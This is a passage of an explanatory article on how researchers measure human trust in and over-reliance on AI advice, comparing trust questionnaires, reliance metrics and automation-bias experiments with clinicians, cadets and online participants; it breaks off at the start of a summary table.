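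The trust ratings also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer from its explanation instead of judging the meal themselves, and they trusted the *inductive* version more. So did nine of 11 people who judged the meals while thinking aloud. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that both exercises made people study explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. If so, a survey taken after a careful demonstration may not predict how users will feel about the system in ordinary work.

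In another part of the experiment, trust and performance rose together. People who saw explanations of either kind trusted the AI more than those who saw only recommendations (3.56 against 3.17) and were more accurate (74% against 68%). In both comparisons, the trust score rose with a change in what people saw beside the recommendation, and an evaluator could tell which change had helped only from people's decisions.

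### Designs that make people think first

If people over-rely because they skim, a designer could make skimming harder. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to do this, which they call cognitive forcing. The three designs made people decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs that immediately showed the suggestion and its explanation. The 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and choose a replacement for it. The AI was simulated and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of cases.

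When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using the ordinary designs followed it 64% of the time, and people using the forcing designs 48%. Correct answers rose by more, from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same cases. The forcing designs therefore reduced the harm from wrong advice but did not eliminate it. They did not improve accuracy over all cases, so people must have benefited less from the AI's correct suggestions.

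Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, but the evidence for this trade-off is mixed. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex than the ordinary ones. Average trust was 3.91 for the ordinary designs and 3.72 for the forcing designs, but this difference was not significant, and neither was the difference in how much people wanted to use them.

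The correlations provide better support. Participants who trusted or liked a design more did significantly worse when the AI was wrong. Trust also rose with over-reliance when the researchers counted only the choice of ingredient to remove, but not when they counted the full decision, including the replacement. Trust had no significant relation to following the AI when it was right. So in this experiment, a high trust score was a mild warning sign.

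The average also obscures a difference between participants with high and low *need for cognition*, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Those in the upper half trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones (3.56 against 3.89), and their over-reliance in choosing the ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Those in the lower half gave both kinds of design the same average trust, 3.93, and their over-reliance fell by a smaller amount that was not significant. The forcing designs therefore lost trust among the people they helped most, and a manager who chose between designs by their trust scores would have been swayed mainly by those people's lower ratings.

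### Recent studies that measured both

More researchers now collect ratings and decisions together. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 also used subjective measures, most often people's confidence in their own decisions. They conclude that high trust does not show that people are relying on a system appropriately, partly because people may trust a system that merely agrees with them.

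Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran one of the larger tests, with 705 participants in two studies, in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* A concept bottleneck model first detects features that people can understand, such as a striped chest on a bird, and then bases its answer on them. Some participants saw only the model's answer, others also saw the features, and others could correct the features and watch the answer change. The model was right in eight of the ten cases each person saw.

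In the first study, people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones. They were right 76% of the time without help and between 81% and 83% of the time with any of the three AI designs. When the model was wrong, people who saw its features without being able to change them were right 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only its answer. Average scores on an eight-item trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between the designs. An evaluator using only the questionnaire would have missed an important 13-point difference in how well people coped with the model's errors.

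The second study, on telling apart two species of sparrow, hints that trust and accuracy can move in opposite directions. People who could correct the features and did so at least once were right 86% of the time, compared with 79% for people who saw only the answer. They also agreed less that the system could outperform a novice, though overall trust again did not differ significantly. However, the 86% excludes the third of the group who never corrected any features, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. People who correct a system's mistakes see that it makes them, so lower trust in its abilities would be a sensible response.

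These studies measured trust once for each design. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked participants to rate their trust from 0 to 10 after every decision, and found a much stronger relationship between trust and what people did next. Lay participants answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. In each of 30 cases, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer, made a final choice and then learned whether each answer had been right.

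When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer more often if their last trust rating was higher, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95 in the three versions of the experiment. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

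These correlations look stronger than they would for an individual, because Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all the decisions made at each trust level and compared the averages, which removes most of the variation between decisions. The pattern is still hard to dismiss, as it appeared with both doctors and lay people, and with both a well-calibrated and an overconfident AI. It also helps explain the other experiments. Higher trust went with more acceptance of both right and wrong advice, so its effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right when it and the person disagree. The same rise in trust scores would improve decisions with a very accurate system and worsen them with one like the face matcher on its hard pairs.

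### Good uses for a trust score

Trust scores seem best suited to predicting uptake. McGrath and colleagues asked participants whether they would follow the system's recommendation. For the medical app, general attitudes, personal details and the description of the app's performance explained 64% of the variation in answers, and adding the trust score raised this to 88%. For the self-driving car, adding it raised the share from 35% to 77%. Participants rated their trust and answered the question about following the recommendation within minutes, and they had only read about the systems, so the scores would surely predict real use less well. But a city whose caseworkers average 2 out of 7 on trust should expect many of them to ignore the software.

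Low scores can also point to disuse. If users don't trust a system known to be accurate, the results from the doctors suggest that those users are rejecting good advice. The score does not show why users distrust the system. A follow-up interview might reveal one memorable error, a confusing screen or a well-founded doubt about a particular kind of case, each of which calls for a different remedy.

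Srinivasan and Thomason used trust ratings to decide when to intervene. When a person's trust rose above 8 out of 10, their system added reasons why its answer might be wrong. Over-reliance in those high-trust cases fell by 10 to 23%, and final decisions became more accurate. Showing the same reasons every time helped less. The method needs a fresh rating after each decision, which few workplaces would accept, and the researchers could not estimate trust accurately enough from people's behaviour alone. McGrath and colleagues' three-item version of the Jian scale would make frequent measurement less of a burden.

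A trust score can also help to show a gap between what people believe about a system and how accurate it is, but only if accuracy is also measured. In *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, an experiment on aviation decisions in hazardous weather, average trust was 4.02 with the baseline tool, 4.57 with a moderately accurate one and 4.58 with the most accurate one. Users noticed the first improvement but apparently not the second, an example of what Lee and See call poor resolution.

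Even then, the evaluator cannot say whether 4.58 out of 7 is too much trust or too little, because no point on the scale corresponds to 70% or 90% accuracy. The evaluator can easily add a question that does measure expected accuracy, such as "Out of 100 cases like these, in how many do you think the system is right?", and ideally ask it separately for easy and hard cases. Airport officers who answered 90 for the difficult faces would be overestimating the matcher by 34 points, and their employer could tell them so before they next used it.

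## Counting over-reliance from people's decisions

Asking airport officers how often they expect a face matcher to be right shows what they believe about it, but not whether they follow it when it is wrong. An evaluator has to learn that from their decisions, which requires knowing the correct answer for every case and usually what each officer thought before seeing the advice. Researchers have devised many ways to calculate a rate of over-reliance from these records, and the same decisions can look alarming or harmless depending on which rate an evaluator reports.

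### Recording a first judgement

In the two-step protocol, people judge each case alone, then see the AI's advice and either keep or change their first answer. Psychologists developed this protocol, which they called the "judge-advisor system", to study how people take advice from one another. In a typical example from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they predicted again and gave a new confidence rating.

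The alternative is to show the advice together with the case and record only the final decision. Each arrangement has several names in the literature. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) lists "human-first" and "sequential" among the terms for deciding before seeing the advice, and "AI-first" and "concurrent" among those for seeing the advice from the start.

Unless people give a first judgement before seeing the AI's advice, an evaluator can't tell whether the advice influenced a final answer that matches it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that it matters ethically whether the AI's advice led someone to a wrong answer or the person would have given it anyway. A *harmful switch* occurs when someone changes a correct first judgement to a wrong answer after wrong advice, so an evaluator can't detect one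 without the first judgement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also needs first judgements to calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could combine them with the AI's advice.

### Eight possible outcomes

The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Suppose the city with the benefit-claims software tests two interfaces, A and B, on 1,000 past claims for which it knows the right answer, either to investigate the claim or to pay it. The caseworkers and the software are both right on 700 claims. Only the software is right on 150, only the caseworkers on 100, and neither on 50. The caseworkers alone are therefore right 80% of the time, and the software alone 85%.

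The numbers in this example are invented, so they have no sampling error. Caseworkers who use interface A give it an average trust score of 5.2 out of 7. They take the software's advice in 120 of the 150 claims where only the software was right, and keep their own answer in 30 of the 100 where only they were right. Interface B has an average trust score of 4.4, and the corresponding numbers are 90 and 70. First judgements are the same in both tests, and nobody changes an answer that matches the software's.

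Raees and Papangelis sort the ways of labelling the eight combinations into three views.

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Claims, A | Claims, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 700 | 700 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
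| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 30 | 70 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 70 | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 120 | 90 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 30 | 60 |
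| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 50 | 50 |

The traditional view compares only the AI's advice with the final decision, leaving out the person's first judgement. The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The appropriateness view, from Schemmer and colleagues, covers the four in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. The dominance view, which Cabitza and others proposed in 2023, labels all eight by whether the outcome was good or bad. Its terms are easy to misread. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means giving up a wrong answer for the AI's right one, which anyone would count as a success.

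The views differ most over the 50 claims on which caseworkers and software made the same mistake. In the traditional view these are over-reliance, because people accepted wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues leave them out, arguing that when all three answers are the same, nobody can observe whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. It is better to count them if the city wants to know how many of the software's errors human review stops, because review stopped none of these. If the city wants to know how many errors the software causes, it is better to leave them out, because the caseworkers had already made the same mistakes themselves.

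### The main measures

Researchers combine these counts into rates. The table gives the usual formulas, with the results for the two interfaces.

| Measure | Formula | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all cases | 940/1,000 = 94% | 870/1,000 = 87% |
| Switch rate | Changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases of first disagreement | 190/250 = 76% | 120/250 = 48% |
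| Over-reliance | Wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 120/150 = 80% | 80/150 = 53% |
| Under-reliance | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 30/850 = 4% | 60/850 = 7% |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first | 120/150 = 80% | 90/150 = 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ cases where only the person was right at first | 30/100 = 30% | 70/100 = 70% |
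| Harmful switches | Number of right first answers changed to wrong ones after wrong advice | 70 | 30 |
| Final accuracy | Right final decisions ÷ all cases | 850/1,000 = 85% | 860/1,000 = 86% |

Interface A scores 80% on both over-reliance and relative AI reliance only by coincidence. Over-reliance is calculated from the 150 claims on which the software was wrong, and relative AI reliance from a different 150, on which only the software was right.

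For answers that are numbers, researchers use the *weight of advice*, which is how far someone moved divided by how far they would have had to move to adopt the advice in full:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a caseworker estimates that a claimant was overpaid by $400, the software estimates $600, and the caseworker settles on $550. The weight is 150/200, or 0.75. If the true figure was $420, the caseworker's error has grown from $20 to $130, but the weight doesn't measure this. The absolute values in the formula also remove the direction of the change, so moving away from the advice, to $350, would give a weight of 0.25. With only two possible answers, the weight is 1 if the person switches to the AI's answer, 0 if they keep their own, and undefined if they agreed with the AI from the start.

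### Agreement and shared errors

Users of interface A agree with the AI seven percentage points more often than users of B, but they make ten more wrong decisions. The 70 extra agreements consist of 30 more corrected mistakes and 40 more switches from a right answer to a wrong one, so most of A's lead in agreement comes from over-reliance.

Most of the agreement also existed before the caseworkers saw the advice. They and the software initially gave the same answer on 750 claims, 50 of them wrong, and all 750 count as agreement for both interfaces. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) therefore regard agreement rates, and other popular rates that ignore the first judgement, as inadequate measures of reliance in *Under what influence*. The switch rate solves this problem by leaving out the 750 claims, but it counts a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one, so it too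 is higher for A.

The interfaces differ more than their final accuracy suggests. Accuracy is only one point higher with B, but A produces more than twice as many harmful switches and makes up for most of them with extra corrections. The gap in accuracy could easily widen if the software got worse. A's users accept four in five of the software's errors, so if a change in the benefit rules made errors more common, they would accept most of the new ones.

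### The choice of denominator

Over-reliance has no single formula. Interface A's 70 harmful switches are 7% of all claims. The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides them by the 250 claims on which the person and the software first disagreed, giving 28%. Srinivasan and Thomason would divide by only the 100 disagreements in which the software was wrong, giving 70%. The traditional formula also adds the 50 shared errors to the numerator and denominator, giving 80%. For interface B, the same four calculations give 3%, 12%, 30% and 53%.

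Each formula ranks B as the safer interface, but the size of the difference depends on the formula, so comparing rates across studies is risky. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, but that rate covers only cases in which they had first chosen a different diagnosis. In Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's study of meals, people using the ordinary designs followed 64% of wrong suggestions. Those designs showed the advice at once, so the rate includes anyone who would have picked the same wrong ingredient unaided. Some of the difference between doctors and lay people may therefore come from how the rates were calculated.

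Another disadvantage of dividing by all first disagreements is that the result depends on the mix of cases. If the city added 250 claims on which only the software was right, interface A's rate would fall from 28% to 14% even if no caseworker became more careful.

Traditional rates can also make over-reliance look like a bigger problem than under-reliance when it is the smaller one. Interface B's users lost 60 right answers by rejecting good advice and 30 by switching to bad advice, yet the over-reliance rate is 53% and the under-reliance rate is 7%. The under-reliance rate is low because its denominator includes 700 claims on which the caseworkers already had the right answer and had nothing to gain from the advice.

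Rates with narrow denominators avoid this problem but use less data. With 1,000 real claims, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points for A's agreement rate but about nine for its relative self-reliance, which uses only 100 claims. An evaluator can avoid most of these difficulties by publishing the eight counts, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they prefer.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

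Schemmer and colleagues report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance as a pair because either is easy to maximise alone. Someone who always switches to the AI's advice gets 100% for AI reliance and 0% for self-reliance, and someone who never switches gets the reverse.

In their own experiment, 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. For half of the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had most affected its answer. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while the drop in relative self-reliance from 72% to 69% was not significant. Average trust was nearly the same, at 4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them.

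Without highlights, people switched in 30% of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 28% of cases where it was wrong and they were right. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that these people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates suggest they were reluctant to switch whatever the advice, which is enough to produce a high self-reliance score. With highlights, the two figures were 39% and 31%, so people were somewhat more responsive to whether the advice was right. The accuracy results support this reading. Compared with people's first judgements, plain advice lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and highlighted advice raised it by 2.5, a significant difference between the groups.

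Explanations can also raise one measure while lowering the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only the features behind the AI's answer. But their relative self-reliance was lower than that of people who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1% and 25%. A company that published only the first result could present its explanations as a success.

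Merging the two into one score brings back the problem, because if an AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept its advice more often will tend to raise the score. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the merged score, overall appropriate reliance, by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

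### The effect of deciding first

The two-step protocol can change what people do with the advice, because it makes them commit to an answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos used it to *reduce* over-reliance, and *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that such designs can also increase under-reliance. If the workplace will show advice immediately, an evaluator who tests software this way adds a safeguard that users will not have. The test will probably understate how often they accept both good and bad advice.

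Cabitza and colleagues compared the two arrangements, but they reported accuracy, not reliance. Fourteen radiologists examined 240 knee scans. Their final accuracy was 77% on the 120 scans where they decided before seeing the advice and 84% on the 120 where they saw it at once. In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned 44 medical professionals to one arrangement or the other to read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The gap was larger, with accuracy of 66% for those who decided first and 82% for those who saw the advice at once.

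Commitment to a first answer is a plausible explanation for the results on the scans. The radiologists who decided first barely improved after seeing the advice, from 76% correct to 77%, although the simulated AI was right 80% of the time. But the two arrangements used different scans, and one set may have been harder.

The ECG result is more puzzling. The AI was right only 70% of the time, so people who saw its advice at once could not have reached 82% just by following it. They must have caught many of its errors, yet the people who decided first were right only 54% of the time before seeing the advice. Perhaps seeing the advice early helped people examine the recording, or perhaps the group that saw it at once happened to include better readers. The researchers can't check, because that group recorded no judgements before seeing the advice.

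Asking people to decide before they see the advice shows who changed their mind and explains the overall result, but showing the advice immediately is closer to how many people will use the system. An evaluator with the resources for both might use the two-step protocol on some cases to count harmful switches, and give immediate advice on others to see whether final accuracy differs.

### Errors of omission

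All the measures so far start from advice that someone accepted or rejected, so they suit errors of commission but can entirely miss errors of omission, which happen when the system gives no alert. Campagner and colleagues, for example, define their measure of automation bias in terms of errors of commission that the AI induces.

Whether the count includes omissions depends on how the system presents its output. The city's software makes a recommendation on every claim, so if it wrongly recommends paying one and the caseworker agrees, the error goes into the table. But suppose a program only marks suspicious spots on scans, and it fails to mark ten tumours that a radiologist reading carefully would have found. The radiologist, used to the program marking tumours, skims the unmarked scans and misses six. An evaluator who counts only responses to marks would count none of these misses as over-reliance.

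Treating an unmarked scan as advice that the scan is normal would include the six in the data. The two-step protocol could still hide them, because it makes the radiologist read each scan before learning whether the program has marked it, which prevents the skimming that causes the error. A test that made the crew of the *Royal Majesty* estimate their position every hour before looking at the display would have hidden their error in the same way. To count omissions, an evaluator has to let people work as they normally would and compare what they miss with what similar people miss without the system.

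### Influence measures in four medical studies

Campagner and colleagues try to go beyond reliance and measure *influence*, the system's capacity to change a user's mind or confidence. They applied these measures to four studies in which clinicians decided first and then saw AI advice. They report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, but the samples they describe add up to 314 people. Of these, 274 watched endoscopy videos, 21 read ECGs, 12 examined knee MRI scans and seven looked at spinal X-rays. Only the X-ray study used a real AI model, and the others simulated one.

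| Measure | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Switches to the AI's answer, as a share of all decisions | 7% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Odds of a right answer with the AI ÷ odds without it | 1.21 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.06 |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

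The X-ray and MRI results are the strongest evidence in this literature against using agreement rates to measure reliance. Final agreement with the AI was almost the same, at 72% and 71%. But orthopaedists reading X-rays switched to the AI's answer in about 20% of decisions and doubled their odds of being right, while radiologists reading MRIs switched in 3% and barely improved. In nearly all the cases where the radiologists agreed with the AI, they had chosen the same answer before seeing its advice. The X-ray figures come from only seven people and 12 images, so the doubling is very uncertain, but the difference in switching is large.

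The bias measures are odds ratios. Automation bias compares the odds of a harmful switch with the odds that someone keeps a right answer after wrong advice. Self-anchoring bias compares the odds that someone with a wrong first answer rejects right advice with the odds that they accept it. For both, a value of 1 means the bad outcome is as common as the good one. For the city's interfaces, automation bias is 2.4 for A and 0.4 for B.

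In all four medical studies automation bias was well below 1, so clinicians resisted wrong advice more often than they followed it. Campagner and colleagues nevertheless describe the 0.30 for ECGs as particularly high and as suggesting over-reliance, although by their own rule a value below 1 is no significant indication of bias. Both descriptions are defensible. A value of 0.30 means clinicians made roughly three harmful switches for every ten times they kept a right answer despite wrong advice. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to the patients in those three cases, which an odds ratio doesn't measure. The radiologists' self-anchoring score of 6.94 is much clearer evidence of a problem, since they mostly rejected advice that would have corrected them.

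The influence index is the rise in agreement between person and AI after the advice, adjusted for chance. It counts movement towards wrong advice as well as right, so it can't establish that the clinicians reading X-rays and ECGs benefited most, although Campagner and colleagues treat their high values as evidence of this. If the two possible answers were equally common among the city's claims, interface A would score 0.38 and B 0.24, although B leads to better decisions. The odds of a right answer are better evidence of benefit, and by that measure X-rays and ECGs do come first.

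Campagner and colleagues also offer a single score for appropriate reliance, which fills a gap by including cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. Advice can matter in these cases by reassuring someone who was wrong and might otherwise have asked a colleague. The score therefore gives credit when, after the AI agrees, a person who is right becomes more confident or a person who is wrong becomes less confident. This makes it depend heavily on confidence ratings. With the same decisions, Interface A would score 15% if nobody's confidence changed and 90% if everyone's moved in the direction the score rewards. A specialist who was right and already certain gets no credit for staying certain. The MRI study's low score of 28% may partly reflect this, so it is weaker evidence of poor reliance than the radiologists' rejection of good advice.

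### What experiments have measured, and in whom

Researchers have not yet settled on a measure. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Thirteen reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance, and without under-reliance figures it is easy to mistake general reluctance to take advice for good judgement. Eight reported agreement rates. The two-step protocol has become close to standard: 20 studies used it and four showed advice immediately, including some that did both.

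The participants are a greater limitation. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly recruited online, and 45% set tasks that had nothing to do with participants' expertise. Seven studies simulated the AI. Most of the tasks had a fixed right answer and advice that people could simply accept or reject. Raees and Papangelis point out that the measures may not carry over to generative AI, whose output can be partly right, or right for one user and not for another. For example, a caseworker might keep two paragraphs of an AI-written assessment and rewrite the third, which is neither switching to the AI's answer nor refusing to switch.

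Using novices affects the counts as well as how far they generalise. Schemmer and colleagues' participants judged about 55% of the reviews correctly on their own, little better than guessing, so each person had only about four right answers that wrong advice could overturn, and the first answers they gave up were often guesses. A pathologist's diagnosis is based on years of training, so a pathologist may be much less ready to change it after wrong advice, or may have more reason to believe that a program able to contradict it must be right.

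## How often experiments find automation bias

Professionals also follow wrong advice, and experiments have found this automation bias in radiologists, pathologists, dermatologists, hospital doctors and future army officers. The published rates vary greatly, and much of the variation comes from how often the AI was wrong and which decisions the researchers counted.

### An early result from mammography

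According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to establish the product's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

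When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 19.8% right, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

These figures compare radiologists' scores when the suggestions were wrong with their scores when the suggestions were right, so they do not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Radiologists reading alone would presumably have scored in between, so part of the 60-point gap in the least experienced group comes from right suggestions raising scores. The radiologists also had a reason to trust the system after ten right suggestions in a row.

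### Right judgements overturned by wrong advice

Experiments that record people's judgements before they see an AI's advice can measure the advice's harms and benefits separately. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue samples. This percentage affects how far doctors can rely on a genetic test of the sample. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged them again with an estimate from a real AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing.

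Across the 560 assisted estimates, wrong advice overturned 38 correct first judgements and right advice corrected 29 wrong ones. The 38 harmful switches are 7% of the total, and Rosbach and colleagues note that an earlier review found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical specialties. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. An evaluator who looked only at average error would have missed that experts were wrong more often than right when they followed the AI across the 25% line.

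Some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who answered 24% the first time could easily answer 27% two weeks later, and we can't subtract this ordinary inconsistency because nobody in the experiment judged the images twice without help. But the denominator of the 7% rate includes many estimates in which a harmful switch was impossible, because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The rate must have been higher when the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong.

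Both kinds of rate are available for the experiment in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The system it tested, CORA, searches medical texts and uses a large language model to write an answer with citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

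CORA was wrong in about one in eight of the 736 decisions. In 48 of the decisions where CORA was wrong, the physician's first answer was right, and in 17 of those 48 (35%) the physician changed it to a wrong one. These harmful switches made up only 2% of all decisions. Chanda and colleagues also report 23 right answers changed to wrong ones, which seems to include six cases in which CORA was right.

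### Physicians who saw the results of their decisions

Neither the pathologists nor the dermatologists learned whether their answers were right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would stop following a bad system once they saw its results. Physicians were asked to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. Each saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

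The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Working drug: "high" patients | Working drug: "low" patients | Useless drug: "high" patients | Useless drug: "low" patients |
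|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

With the working drug, the average physician treated about ten fewer of the 30 "low" patients than of the 30 "high" ones, enough to prevent roughly five recoveries. This difference in treatment then made the label seem correct, because about 65% of "high" patients and 48% of "low" patients would recover at these treatment rates. The gap arose only because fewer "low" patients received the drug. To discover that the label was wrong, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

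The experiments are weaker evidence about AI in particular, because no physicians worked without labels or with labels from a human. The same team had earlier found the same pattern in internet users who were not told that the labels came from an AI. People also tend to think useless treatments work when most patients recover anyway, which probably explains part of the high ratings in the second experiment. Physicians who know nothing else about an invented disease have good reason to follow the label at first, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, but still believing it after 60 patients is harder to justify.

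### Wrong diagnoses from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

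Physicians offered the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered sound ones. Their leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14 percentage points for reasoning and 18 for the leading diagnosis. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the loss on them was about twice as large. The trial again compared wrong advice with right advice, so it can't show how many of these diagnoses the physicians would have got right alone.

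In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) did measure unaided decisions. They asked 259 US clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. These patients can have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each. When the AI was wrong about a condition, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time after seeing its predictions. This drop of 12 percentage points is a much better estimate of harm than the gap in the mammography experiment, because it excludes the benefit of correct advice.

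### Cadets and annotators

Soldiers may have much less time to decide than doctors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They usually then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and university-educated, who had taken the same test three years earlier.

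On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed the AI to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Only about half of those trials contained wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, the rates estimated with the researchers' statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The 45% figure is probably too high. The number of trials is what one would expect if the researchers had included every easy trial with AI advice, even those where the person already agreed with it. Only about half of these trials contained right advice, so a 45% rate would mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten right recommendations. Many of these people had probably already given the right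 answer and had nothing to change.

The cadets' average trust in AI was almost the same as the public's (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a survey of trust would not have predicted that the cadets would follow wrong advice half as often. They also switched about as often for a human analyst as for an AI (6.1% and 6.5% of the time), which suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias may be deference to advice of any kind.

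In the largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people recruited online checked figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers varied whether the first three of ten suggestions were right, whether people who flagged an error had to supply the correction, and whether accuracy earned a bonus. People who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. Attitude to AI, surveyed a week earlier, was the strongest predictor of performance, and sceptics caught errors more reliably than enthusiasts.

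### Why the rates cannot be ranked

These figures measure different things, so ranking them would not show that radiologists are the most biased group and cadets the least.

| Experiment | People | How often the AI was wrong | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
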